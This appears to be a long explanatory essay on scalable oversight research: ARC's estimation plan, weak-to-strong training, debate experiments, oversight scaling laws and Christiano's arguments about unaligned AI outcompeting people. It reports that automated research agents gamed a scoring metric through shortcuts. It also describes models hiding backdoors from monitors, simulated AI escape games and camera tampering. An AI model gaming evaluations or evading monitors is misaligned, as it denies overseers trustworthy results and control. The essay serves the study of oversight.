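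GPT-2, an early language model, writes "Obama" after "Barack" because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training text. Any explanation of a model's behaviour has to include some facts like this without explaining them further. But an explanation that also treats "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as a plain fact about the data won't reveal when a model behaves well only to pass its tests.

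Asking for deeper explanations can also lead the search towards irrelevant discoveries. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm that looked for the best explanation of these facts could use up its compute rediscovering gravity before it reached anything relevant to deception.

Explanations that refer to goals are also risky. People expect to find food in a shop because competent staff want to stock the shelves. Similarly, someone could explain the SmartVault's pictures by saying that a competent system has the goal of making the camera show a diamond. That explanation applies equally to a system that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the camera.

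One of Matolcsi's objections to low probability estimation is that the estimation error may be much larger than the very small probabilities being estimated. An estimator with a typical error of 1 in a million could not distinguish a model that causes a catastrophe once in 100 million uses from one that does so once in a trillion, and training against its estimates would mostly respond to errors. In reply, an ARC researcher counted this among the most serious objections, along with false alarms in anomaly detection and facts that have no internal explanation.

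### ARC's answers and its plan in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. In his replies to Matolcsi, Christiano distinguishes facts about the data from facts about computation. ARC used to consider accepting some results of computation without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, but it now aims to explain all of them. An estimator should be able to use a model's weights to predict how much losing a queen reduces the model's chance of winning, more accurately than one could by having the model play many games.

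Only facts about the outside world would then remain unexplained, and ARC would prefer the simplest set that accounts for the model's performance. This preference should rule out "this model always behaves well" as a starting assumption, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself, unlike a simple fact such as "Obama follows Barack".

ARC also no longer plans to allocate search effort according to which facts seem important. A single explanation, about as large as the network, would cover whatever structure training had created. The estimator would handle the remaining details by using more computation on questions that require a more precise answer.

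These answers make the plan clearer but also more ambitious. The overview describes it in four steps:

1. Watch training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

Theory also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect some hidden behaviours in a finished network. This is one reason ARC wants to watch training instead of inspecting only the finished network.

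For the third step, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is willing to learn from samples of real inputs. The overview argues that training may have shaped a model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. The second step, turning structure into advice, is the least developed. The researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of it, and would regard continued failure there as a serious warning sign. ARC has also opened part of the easier problem to outsiders through a contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

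Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them is practical for neural networks below 50 percent. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi recalled that his colleagues usually put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, and his own estimate was much lower. Christiano still considers the work worthwhile as a backup in case existing methods fail. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

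## What experiments show about weak overseers and strong systems

Researchers can also test oversight directly by having a weak overseer judge or train a stronger system. As with planted secrets, they need the right answers to score the result, so they usually choose tasks they can grade themselves and then handicap the overseer.

### How experimenters create the gap

The simplest way to handicap an overseer is to use a less capable AI model in that role. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), the small model GPT-4o mini judged arguments that stronger models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made about school mathematics problems. Experimenters can also hide information from the overseer. In tests based on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, the debaters can read the passage but the judge cannot. When the overseers are human, experimenters can recruit people who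 lack the expertise a task requires and have experts mark the results.

Some overseers lack information because they cannot see a text. Others, such as smaller models and non-experts, lack reasoning ability. How much a debate can help depends on which is missing. Suppose a judge who hasn't read a story is asked why a ship's captain turned back. A debater who has read it can quote the sentence in which the captain discovers that the fuel is low, and the judge can then answer at once. Suppose instead that the judge can read all forty lines of a proof, and line 23 contains a faulty inference. A debater who points to line 23 saves her a search, but she still has to understand why the inference fails.

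Earlier results fit this distinction. The usual comparison for debate is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that debate can beat consultancy when it brings out evidence from a hidden passage. Debate's advantage was smaller when researchers gave weak judges problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Experiments with hidden texts are therefore likely to overstate how much debate would help an overseer who has all the evidence but cannot work through it.

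### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model could learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knew. The OpenAI researchers trained three models for each task:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels. Its predictions on new examples became the "weak labels".
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
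3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. They called its performance the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copied every weak label would also be right 60 percent of the time and have a PGR of zero. On yes-or-no questions, a positive PGR means the student was right more often than wrong when it disagreed with its supervisor. But even with a PGR of 0.8, this student would be wrong on 16 percent of questions, compared with 10 percent for the ceiling.

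The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40 percent with supervisors closer to their own size. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10 percent. This task is also the closest to real oversight, because developers use such predictions to train assistants.

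Results on the language questions improved greatly when the researchers added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In chess, results improved when the researchers used a chain of models of increasing size, each of which trained the next. The chain did not improve predictions of people's preferences.

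A wider gap seems to make the problem worse on some tasks but not others. Larger students recovered a larger share of the gap in the language experiments but a smaller share in chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the supervisor dropped further behind the student's ceiling.

These experiments also bear on the evaluation simulator, since a student could simply learn to predict its supervisor's labels, and to some extent students did. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. However, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, while someone worried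 about simulators might expect the opposite.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this may not continue. A future system will probably have a detailed model of human behaviour, whereas their students may have had no features that helped them imitate a small model's errors. The students had also already been trained on a great deal of human writing, including examples of good performance on similar tasks. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in that writing, and might be harder to bring out.

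### Training without any labels

If an overseer's labels contain systematic errors, developers might do better to ignore them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label its own training examples. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation, searches for the set of labels D that gives the highest value of

U(D) = α · Σ log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

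The sum measures how well the model can predict each label y<sub>i</sub> from the example x<sub>i</sub> and all the other labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labeled "true". The number α sets the balance between the two.

The claims 17 + 25 = 42, 17 + 25 = 43, 38 + 14 = 52 and 38 + 14 = 54 can each be labelled "true" or "false". If only the two correct sums are labelled "true", the labels follow a rule the model has learned, so it can predict any one of them from the rest. If only 17 + 25 = 42 and 38 + 14 = 54 are labelled "true", the labels don't contradict each other, but the model finds no rule that explains them. Labelling only the two wrong sums "true" would also follow a rule, but a model trained on a lot of text has learned what "true" usually means and assigns those labels a lower probability.

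Thousands of examples have too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and then adds or revises one at a time. It resolves contradictions as they arise and keeps a change if it raises the score. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

The researchers trained Llama 3 models on these labels and compared them with models trained on correct or human labels:

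| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

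The last task is unusual because the model was much better at it than people, who were right about 60 percent of the time. The researchers could still check the model's answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. Training the model on its own labels brought out nearly all of its ability, whereas training on human labels would have kept it closer to human accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with the human labels Anthropic uses in production. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. A scoring model based on Claude 4 Opus graded the replies, so the comparison depends on how well that model scores replies.

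To show where the method fails, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and its labels matched the invented preference no better than chance. The method finds the rule that is the most natural reading of the task for the model, which may not be the rule the overseer has in mind.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods of this kind are not fully unsupervised if pretraining is counted. A model learns which labels belong together from its pretraining text, most of which people wrote. This helps explain why the method works so well for truth and helpfulness, but it gives less reason to expect it to work for a concept nobody has written about.

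Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested similar methods on less convenient data. They used probes and prompts, including a labelling method that needs less compute and has similar accuracy, rather than retraining models on self-generated labels as Wen's group had done. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

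In another test, the researchers used the methods to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about solutions to mathematics problems.

A third test was to find malicious computer commands after training on examples that were all or almost all safe, which is what developers would usually have. No method trained on those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of two numbers, a much easier task, reached 0.87 with the larger of two models but only 0.67 with the smaller. Combining many probes, or adding labelled easy examples to unsupervised training, helped only partly.

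### AI agents improve the score

The largest improvement in weak-to-strong training came from AI agents that did the research themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small Qwen models. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97 percent. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

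The task was again to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer. OpenAI's students had recovered about 10 percent of the gap on this task, and one of the agents' methods recovered 93 percent. The method used contrast-consistent search, the probe that needs no labels, to find a direction inside the strong model. It gave more weight to examples where this probe agreed with the weak labels, then adjusted the student to make confident predictions that stayed the same when the two replies were swapped.

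The improvement did not carry over reliably. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but a second method worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within random variation. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's preferences.

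The agents also found ways to score well without solving the intended problem. On the mathematics data, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding data, they identified which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. The researchers therefore had the agents develop their methods on the chat data, where such shortcuts were harder to find.

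The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn their PGR each time. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. The 97 percent figure therefore shows how quickly agents can improve a method when someone has the answers and reports a score, which an overseer without the answers can't do.

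### Debate before human and model judges

Unlike weak-to-strong training, which is meant to overcome the overseer's mistakes, debate is meant to prevent them. Theorems on debate give conditions under which honest strategies should win, but they don't show whether real judges follow the arguments. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in a prominent early experiment where the judges couldn't see the passages being debated. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 percent without help to 88 percent, and model judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent.

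Zhang and colleagues review this experiment and two others from 2023 and 2024. In these studies, judges were less accurate with a single consultant than with two debaters. Many of the errors people made with a human consultant happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that in Khan's experiment, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

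Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right 50 percent of the time. If a real assistant gave the right answer 90 percent of the time, a judge who always agreed with it would be right 90 percent of the time. Beating consultancy therefore shows that debate protects judges from a persuasive liar, but not that it would improve on an assistant that is usually honest.

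*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* uses a more direct measure. It runs each protocol twice, with the AI system arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and compares the system's rewards. The more the reward for arguing for the right answer exceeds the other, the more the protocol encourages the system to argue for the truth.

Newer experiments record judges' beliefs before the debate, which helps separate the debate's effect from what the judges already knew. The two studies in this table used different questions, so their rows are not directly comparable.

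| Study | Judge | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
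| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Hearing from a single adviser, called a consultant, was most harmful for people who held mainstream beliefs and whose consultant disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent. Consultants tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right, while debate brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

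The second study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found a larger gain for people. If debate had no effect, a difference of this size would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The evidence on model judges is weaker. GPT-5.2's improvement and Claude Sonnet 4's decline are both near the usual threshold for statistical significance, one just inside and the other just outside. If the decline is real, Claude Sonnet 4 switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right.

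The study also reports that people's improvement carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. But the p-value for this comparison was 1.0, so the data provide no real evidence of an effect.

Other ways of helping a judge have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People spotted some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a concern for amplification, which relies on such steps. In another experiment, a language model's explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In a third, model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

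Zhang's group also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. When the researchers told the other model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner usually rejected it. No people took part, so the simulations do not show how reliably a person would carry out the same checks.

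### Scaling laws for oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how an overseer's success changes as the gap in ability between it and the system it oversees widens. They had many language models play games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, Houdini.

Each model received separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the Guard's rating is E<sub>G</sub> and Houdini's is E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

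1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. A Guard rated 200 points lower wins about 24 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent.

The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability g. They expected a curve with two bends:

- Below some level g<sub>1</sub>, a model is too weak to play properly, and extra ability makes no difference.
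- Between g<sub>1</sub> and a higher level g<sub>2</sub>, the rating rises in a straight line.
- Above g<sub>2</sub>, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so the rating stops rising.

They tested the idea on a simple game in which players take turns adding to a count and the first to say "21" wins. The ratings broadly followed the predicted curve, with a plateau once models had found the perfect strategy. In the more realistic games, they left a plateau out of the curve when the data did not show one.

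The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different models. This is a reasonable choice for current systems, though the ratings partly reflect style. They also depend on people being able to tell which reply is better, so they would become less informative for systems whose work people cannot judge.

In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. The pattern was reversed in a game where one player, Houdini, hides malicious behaviour in a program and another, the Guard, tries to detect it. Houdini's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's hardly rose. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

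Engels and colleagues next considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. An overseer facing a system with 400 more points of general ability has a 50 percent chance of success. If an intermediate model is halfway between them, each step has a 76 percent chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is about 58 percent. Without the overseers' advantage, adding the intermediate model would lower the overall chance from 9 percent to 6 percent.

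The researchers used the fitted lines to calculate the best number of steps for each game. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chances of success were:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers find the hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
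| Backdoor code | Detect malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

On these estimates, oversight at this gap would fail about nine times in ten in two of the games. The success rate in debate would be much higher than in the other games, but only slightly above the 50 percent that a judge would achieve by tossing a coin.

The percentages are projections, and nobody observed a chain of models overseeing one another. The calculation assumes that the straight lines continue and that the steps don't affect each other. The models were also told to behave deceptively, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently. In the wargame, models only described how they would escape, and another model decided whether they had succeeded. In the debates, the two sides never cooperated against the judge. The method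 of measuring how each side's skill grows is therefore more useful than the success rates.

### Teaching people a stronger system's ideas

An overseer might also close part of the gap by learning from the stronger system. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They looked for directions in its activations that corresponded to strategic ideas. They kept the ideas that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to go beyond those found in human games.

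Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. The result suggests that experts can learn some of a stronger system's knowledge even when nobody has a name for it. This is one of the few experiments on ontology mismatch whose participants were already among the best in the world at the task.

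Four players are a small sample, and they may have improved partly through practice. Their answers also counted as correct only when they matched AlphaZero's own choice. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's wins show that it plays well. But if a system had an incentive to mislead its students, they would score higher by adopting its errors.

### Questions without an answer key

In all of these experiments, the researchers could check the answers using experts, a hidden passage, a blogger's own statement or a program with a winning record. None of the experiments tests whether a method brings out knowledge that the researchers have no way to check.

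The answer key often matters for more than the final score. When OpenAI's student models trained on language tasks, their true accuracy peaked before training ended. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but only someone with the correct labels could have identified the peak. Following earlier work, Canavan and colleagues used the answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true". Anthropic's agents needed a score after each attempt to measure their progress.

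Researchers could make these tests stricter by fixing every setting in advance, keeping the answers secret until the end, and including the misleading cues that caused trouble in the stress tests. They could also use questions that nobody can answer yet but that events will settle within months. Such tests would show whether a method works without guidance from the answer key, but only for questions whose answers eventually become available.

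For other questions, a method could fail without anyone noticing. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. If the method tracked some feature other than truth, it would keep producing confident labels, and the developers might find out only after serious harm. Good results on tasks with known answers make such a failure less likely, but nobody can measure how much less, because people can't check the method's answers to these other questions.

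## How the gap could become a competitive advantage

Overseers who cannot check a system's answers can decline to act on them. How much this disadvantages them depends on what others do. If a rival uses facts that the overseers have to ignore, the rival may end up with more money, better technology and more influence. Christiano's analysis of this risk starts from a game theory argument that proves a player has a winning strategy without showing what it is.

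### A proof that names no moves

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and the other tries to connect the left edge to the right. The game cannot end in a draw, so one of the players must have a strategy that beats every defence. The mathematician John Nash showed in the 1940s that it is the first player:

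1. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy.
2. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second.
3. If the strategy called for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player could place another stone anywhere and ignore that one instead. An extra stone never does its owner any harm in Hex.
4. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, so the first player must have one.

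On a three-by-three board, the strategy is easy to find. The first player takes the centre, which touches two cells in the top row and two in the bottom row. Whenever the opponent takes one cell of either pair, the first player takes the other.

The proof also covers a 100 by 100 board, but it doesn't help the player choose a move there. A program that played perfectly from every position could find out who wins by playing both sides to the end. Finding the winner from any given position is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, so no efficient program can play perfectly on boards of every size unless P equals PSPACE.

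The proof also requires that both players have equivalent moves available and that an extra move never hurts, as in Hex. It fails for chess, where a player sometimes has only moves that make the position worse.

### From Hex to the long-run future

In 2019 Christiano applied the idea to competition between people and unaligned AI systems, which pursue goals people do not share. His strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever such a system could do to shape the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence its owners can decide how to use later, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the very long run.

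The assumption supports an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gained influence as effectively as the AI did, each of the 100 players would expect an equal share, so people together would expect to keep 99 percent.

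Taylor's theorems cover much less than this, since they concern games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. One theorem holds only for a very specific type of game, and another assumes that the coalition has a certain size and knows the other players' strategies in advance. In the comments on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that real competition has no fixed total. If all 100 players adopted an aggressive strategy that destroyed 60 percent of what they were competing for, people would still hold 99 percent of the remainder, but that would be less than 40 percent of the original total.

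Christiano supports the assumption with examples of ordinary ways to gain resources. If an unaligned AI makes money by some method, an aligned one can use the same method and pay the proceeds into a different account. A majority can also copy strategies that depend on cooperating with like-minded people, because it has more such people.

He listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The one he considered most important is that people might learn to build capable AI systems without learning to align them. Several others would remain even if alignment were solved:

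- **Threats.** A group with 1 percent of the world's resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half. The majority cannot usefully make the same threat.
- **Fragility.** People need food, air and a functioning ecosystem. An AI that needs none of these could threaten to release an engineered plague, though it might depend on complicated infrastructure of its own.
- **Persuasion.** If a simple ideology is easier to spread than a subtle set of values, its supporters can gain influence in a way that others cannot copy.
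- **Coordination.** AI systems with explicit goals might agree on a compromise between them more easily than people can, and so work together more efficiently.
- **Other priorities.** People want to enjoy their resources as well as use them to shape the future.

The last of these can matter a lot. Suppose an AI holds 1 percent of all resources and devotes all of it to long-run influence, while people devote only a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI's 1 unit would then compete with 9.9, and it could expect about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might partly reverse by taxing savers.

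Christiano concluded that the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to be a useful default, which lets researchers concentrate on the exceptions. Some readers thought his own list showed the opposite. They disagreed partly about the assumption's purpose. Wei Dai suggested that it works better as a goal, in which case each failure is a problem to solve. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, but would welcome a separate name for the goal.

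### When nobody can recognise the good plan

In 2020 Christiano connected this assumption with inaccessible information, the facts that we can't get out of a model through either checking or transfer. Let A be a plan that an unaligned AI could use to reach some arbitrary goal, and let A* be a counterpart that would help people get what they want in the long run without putting them at a disadvantage in the short run. If most people's AI systems carried out plans like A*, systems carrying out plans like A would not outcompete them.

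But people also have to know which plan is A*. An AI that tries to maximize paperclips can rank its plans by how many it expects each to produce. People would need to rank theirs by how well human life would go afterward. If the first ranking is accessible and the second is not, A* could be available but useless. Similarly, Hex players know that a winning strategy exists but not which moves belong to it.

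Christiano argued that this would become a safety problem under three conditions:

- People care about inaccessible facts, so they cannot judge plans by their accessible consequences alone.
- Inaccessible facts give a competitive advantage to those who can use them.
- Some AI systems can use such facts to gain influence, for instance because they pursue a long-term goal that is itself accessible.

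If people cared only about accessible facts, they could directly ask for what they wanted. If inaccessible facts gave no advantage, people could ignore them without falling behind. And if no AI system could use inaccessible facts for its own ends, people would only miss an opportunity.

### Whether people could settle for what they can check

Suppose somebody cared only about living as long as possible, and an AI system's estimates of life expectancy were accessible. That person could ask which actions lead to the longest life and then take them.

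Most aims are not like this. People want their families to be safe, not just to look safe on camera. They care about what others feel as well as what others say, and about events too distant in space or time to check. They also want to reach correct moral conclusions, rather than merely believe they have.

A common reply is that people could aim only to gather resources and protect themselves for now, and leave the difficult questions for later. This is the purpose of flexible influence. People would not have to predict whether a plan will turn out well in a thousand years, but they would still need to know whether it would leave them in a good position next year.

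Even a bank balance shows how hard this can be. The owner can check what the statement says, but that is different from knowing who effectively controls the account or what would happen if the owner tried to spend the money. Normally the statement is excellent evidence about both, but it becomes poor evidence if a capable opponent can alter it or arrange for the owner to pay hidden costs in exchange for a higher balance.

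The condition that people care about inaccessible facts therefore seems well supported. It is less clear how often the difference between an indicator and what it indicates would matter, because that depends on how much effort somebody puts into exploiting the difference.

### The company run by A/B tests

Christiano illustrates the competitive advantage mainly with an imaginary company that makes every decision by A/B testing, which means showing two versions of something to different customers and keeping the one that scores better on a chosen measure. This company would use up everything it did not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, its research would stop, and it would get into trouble with regulators.

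A series of successful tests could ruin a company. Suppose each change to its website brings in an extra $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. Each change also complicates the code, which adds an hour a week to the engineers' work. At $60 an hour, this comes to $3,120 a year. Each change therefore loses $720 a year, even though its test showed a gain. After 500 such changes, the company is losing $360,000 a year.

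This company could solve its problem by recording the engineers' hours. Nobody had measured the cost, but it was accessible, and a competent manager would soon have noticed it. The same is true of much of what the imaginary company neglects. The example supports Christiano's conclusion only if it involves costs that nobody can measure even after looking, or that people can measure only when it is too late.

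Real companies handle some of these costs by trusting trained intuition, such as an engineer's sense that code will be hard to maintain. Christiano worries that superhuman businesses will depend on similar judgements by AI systems, which people have no comparable reason to trust. He expects such facts to matter even more in biology, cybersecurity, finance and social manipulation.

There is little direct evidence. In Engels and colleagues' code-review game, attackers gained far more from greater general ability than reviewers did, which fits his concern. But the AlphaZero teaching study suggests that experts can learn some of a stronger system's ideas, which would narrow the gap. Neither experiment measured how much a whole organisation would lose by acting only on facts it could check.

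### An opponent who can compute more

Game theorists can calculate exactly how much advantage greater computation gives in some games. In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails each round. The matcher wins if the choices agree, and the hider wins if they differ. A hider who tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, no matter how clever the matcher is.

Now suppose the hider has no coin during the game and instead uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. The matcher knows the program but not the seed. If the seed has n bits, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible seeds. A matcher with enough computation can run the program on all of them and, after each round, discard every seed that would have produced a different choice from the hider's.

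Each round typically eliminates about half of the wrong seeds. With n = 20, there are 1,048,576 seeds at the start. After 20 rounds, about one wrong seed remains on average. After 30 rounds, there are usually none left, and the matcher can predict every choice from then on.

The matcher can also do well before the search is complete by guessing whatever most of the remaining seeds predict. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of those seeds, so the matcher makes at most 20 wrong guesses, however long the game lasts. In 1,000 rounds, it wins at least 980.

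The matcher did not need secret information to do this, since it saw only moves that both players could see. Its strategy is also easy to describe, but even a hider who understood it perfectly could not use it after swapping roles without enough computing power to search a million seeds.

However, the hider can easily protect itself by using a longer seed. Each additional bit takes one more coin toss before the game and doubles the work of searching. With 128 bits there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> seeds, and a computer that tested a trillion every second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all. If the generator is cryptographically secure, no efficient opponent can do noticeably better than chance by any method.

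More computation therefore gives an advantage only if it can overcome the other side's defences, and in some games a good defence takes almost no computation. Encryption gives people similar protection in practice. But randomness protects the hider only against prediction. It would not help a company discover a better medicine or predict which technology will be valuable in ten years, and Christiano's argument is mostly about advantages of that kind.

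### How an advantage compounds

An advantage in the rate of growth is more dangerous than a one-time gain, because it can eventually overcome any head start. Suppose an unaligned AI begins with 1 percent of the world's resources and doubles them every year, while people begin with 99 percent and grow theirs by 50 percent a year. The ratio of the AI's resources to theirs is multiplied by 2/1.5, or 4/3, each year. It starts at 1/99, so the two sides are equal when

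(4/3)<sup>t</sup> = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(4/3) ≈ 16 years.

The AI's share is only about 4 percent after five years, about 15 percent after ten, and 76 percent after 20. The majority would still look secure for much of the time when it could most easily address the problem.

The result is very sensitive to the difference between the two growth rates:

| People's annual growth | AI's annual growth | Years until the AI overtakes people |
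|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 16 |
| 80% | 100% | 44 |
| 90% | 100% | 90 |
| 95% | 100% | 181 |
| 99% | 100% | 917 |

If caution halves people's growth, they have less than a generation to find a better method of oversight. If it reduces their growth by a twentieth, they have nearly two centuries, which might be long enough. A small disadvantage can therefore be tolerable even if nobody removes it completely.

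The model also assumes that rapid growth can continue. By the sixteenth year, the world's total resources would be about 1,300 times larger than at the start. If growth stopped after a tenfold increase, the AI would hold only about 5 percent of the total. It would then need some other advantage, such as a credible threat, to gain control.

These growth rates are invented, and nobody has measured how much slower an organisation grows when it ignores inaccessible facts. In the model, the danger depends on how much knowing those facts adds to growth and for how long, so both would need to be measured. Evidence that AI systems know things their overseers don't is not enough to establish the danger.

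### Whether an AI could plan with such facts

The remaining condition is that some AI system can use inaccessible facts to pursue an ambitious long-term goal. Christiano argued that only one such goal needs to be accessible, provided that gaining influence would help achieve it. For example, developers might train a system to increase its total reward over the next 50 minutes. If its behaviour transferred to longer periods, it could end up planning to increase total reward over the next 50 years.

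He saw an asymmetry here. People can benefit only if one particular quantity is accessible, namely how well things are going for them, whereas access to almost any long-term quantity would be enough for a dangerous system to exist. Suppose there were 50 such quantities, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being accessible. The chance that at least one was accessible would be about 92 percent, while the chance for any particular one would still be 5 percent.

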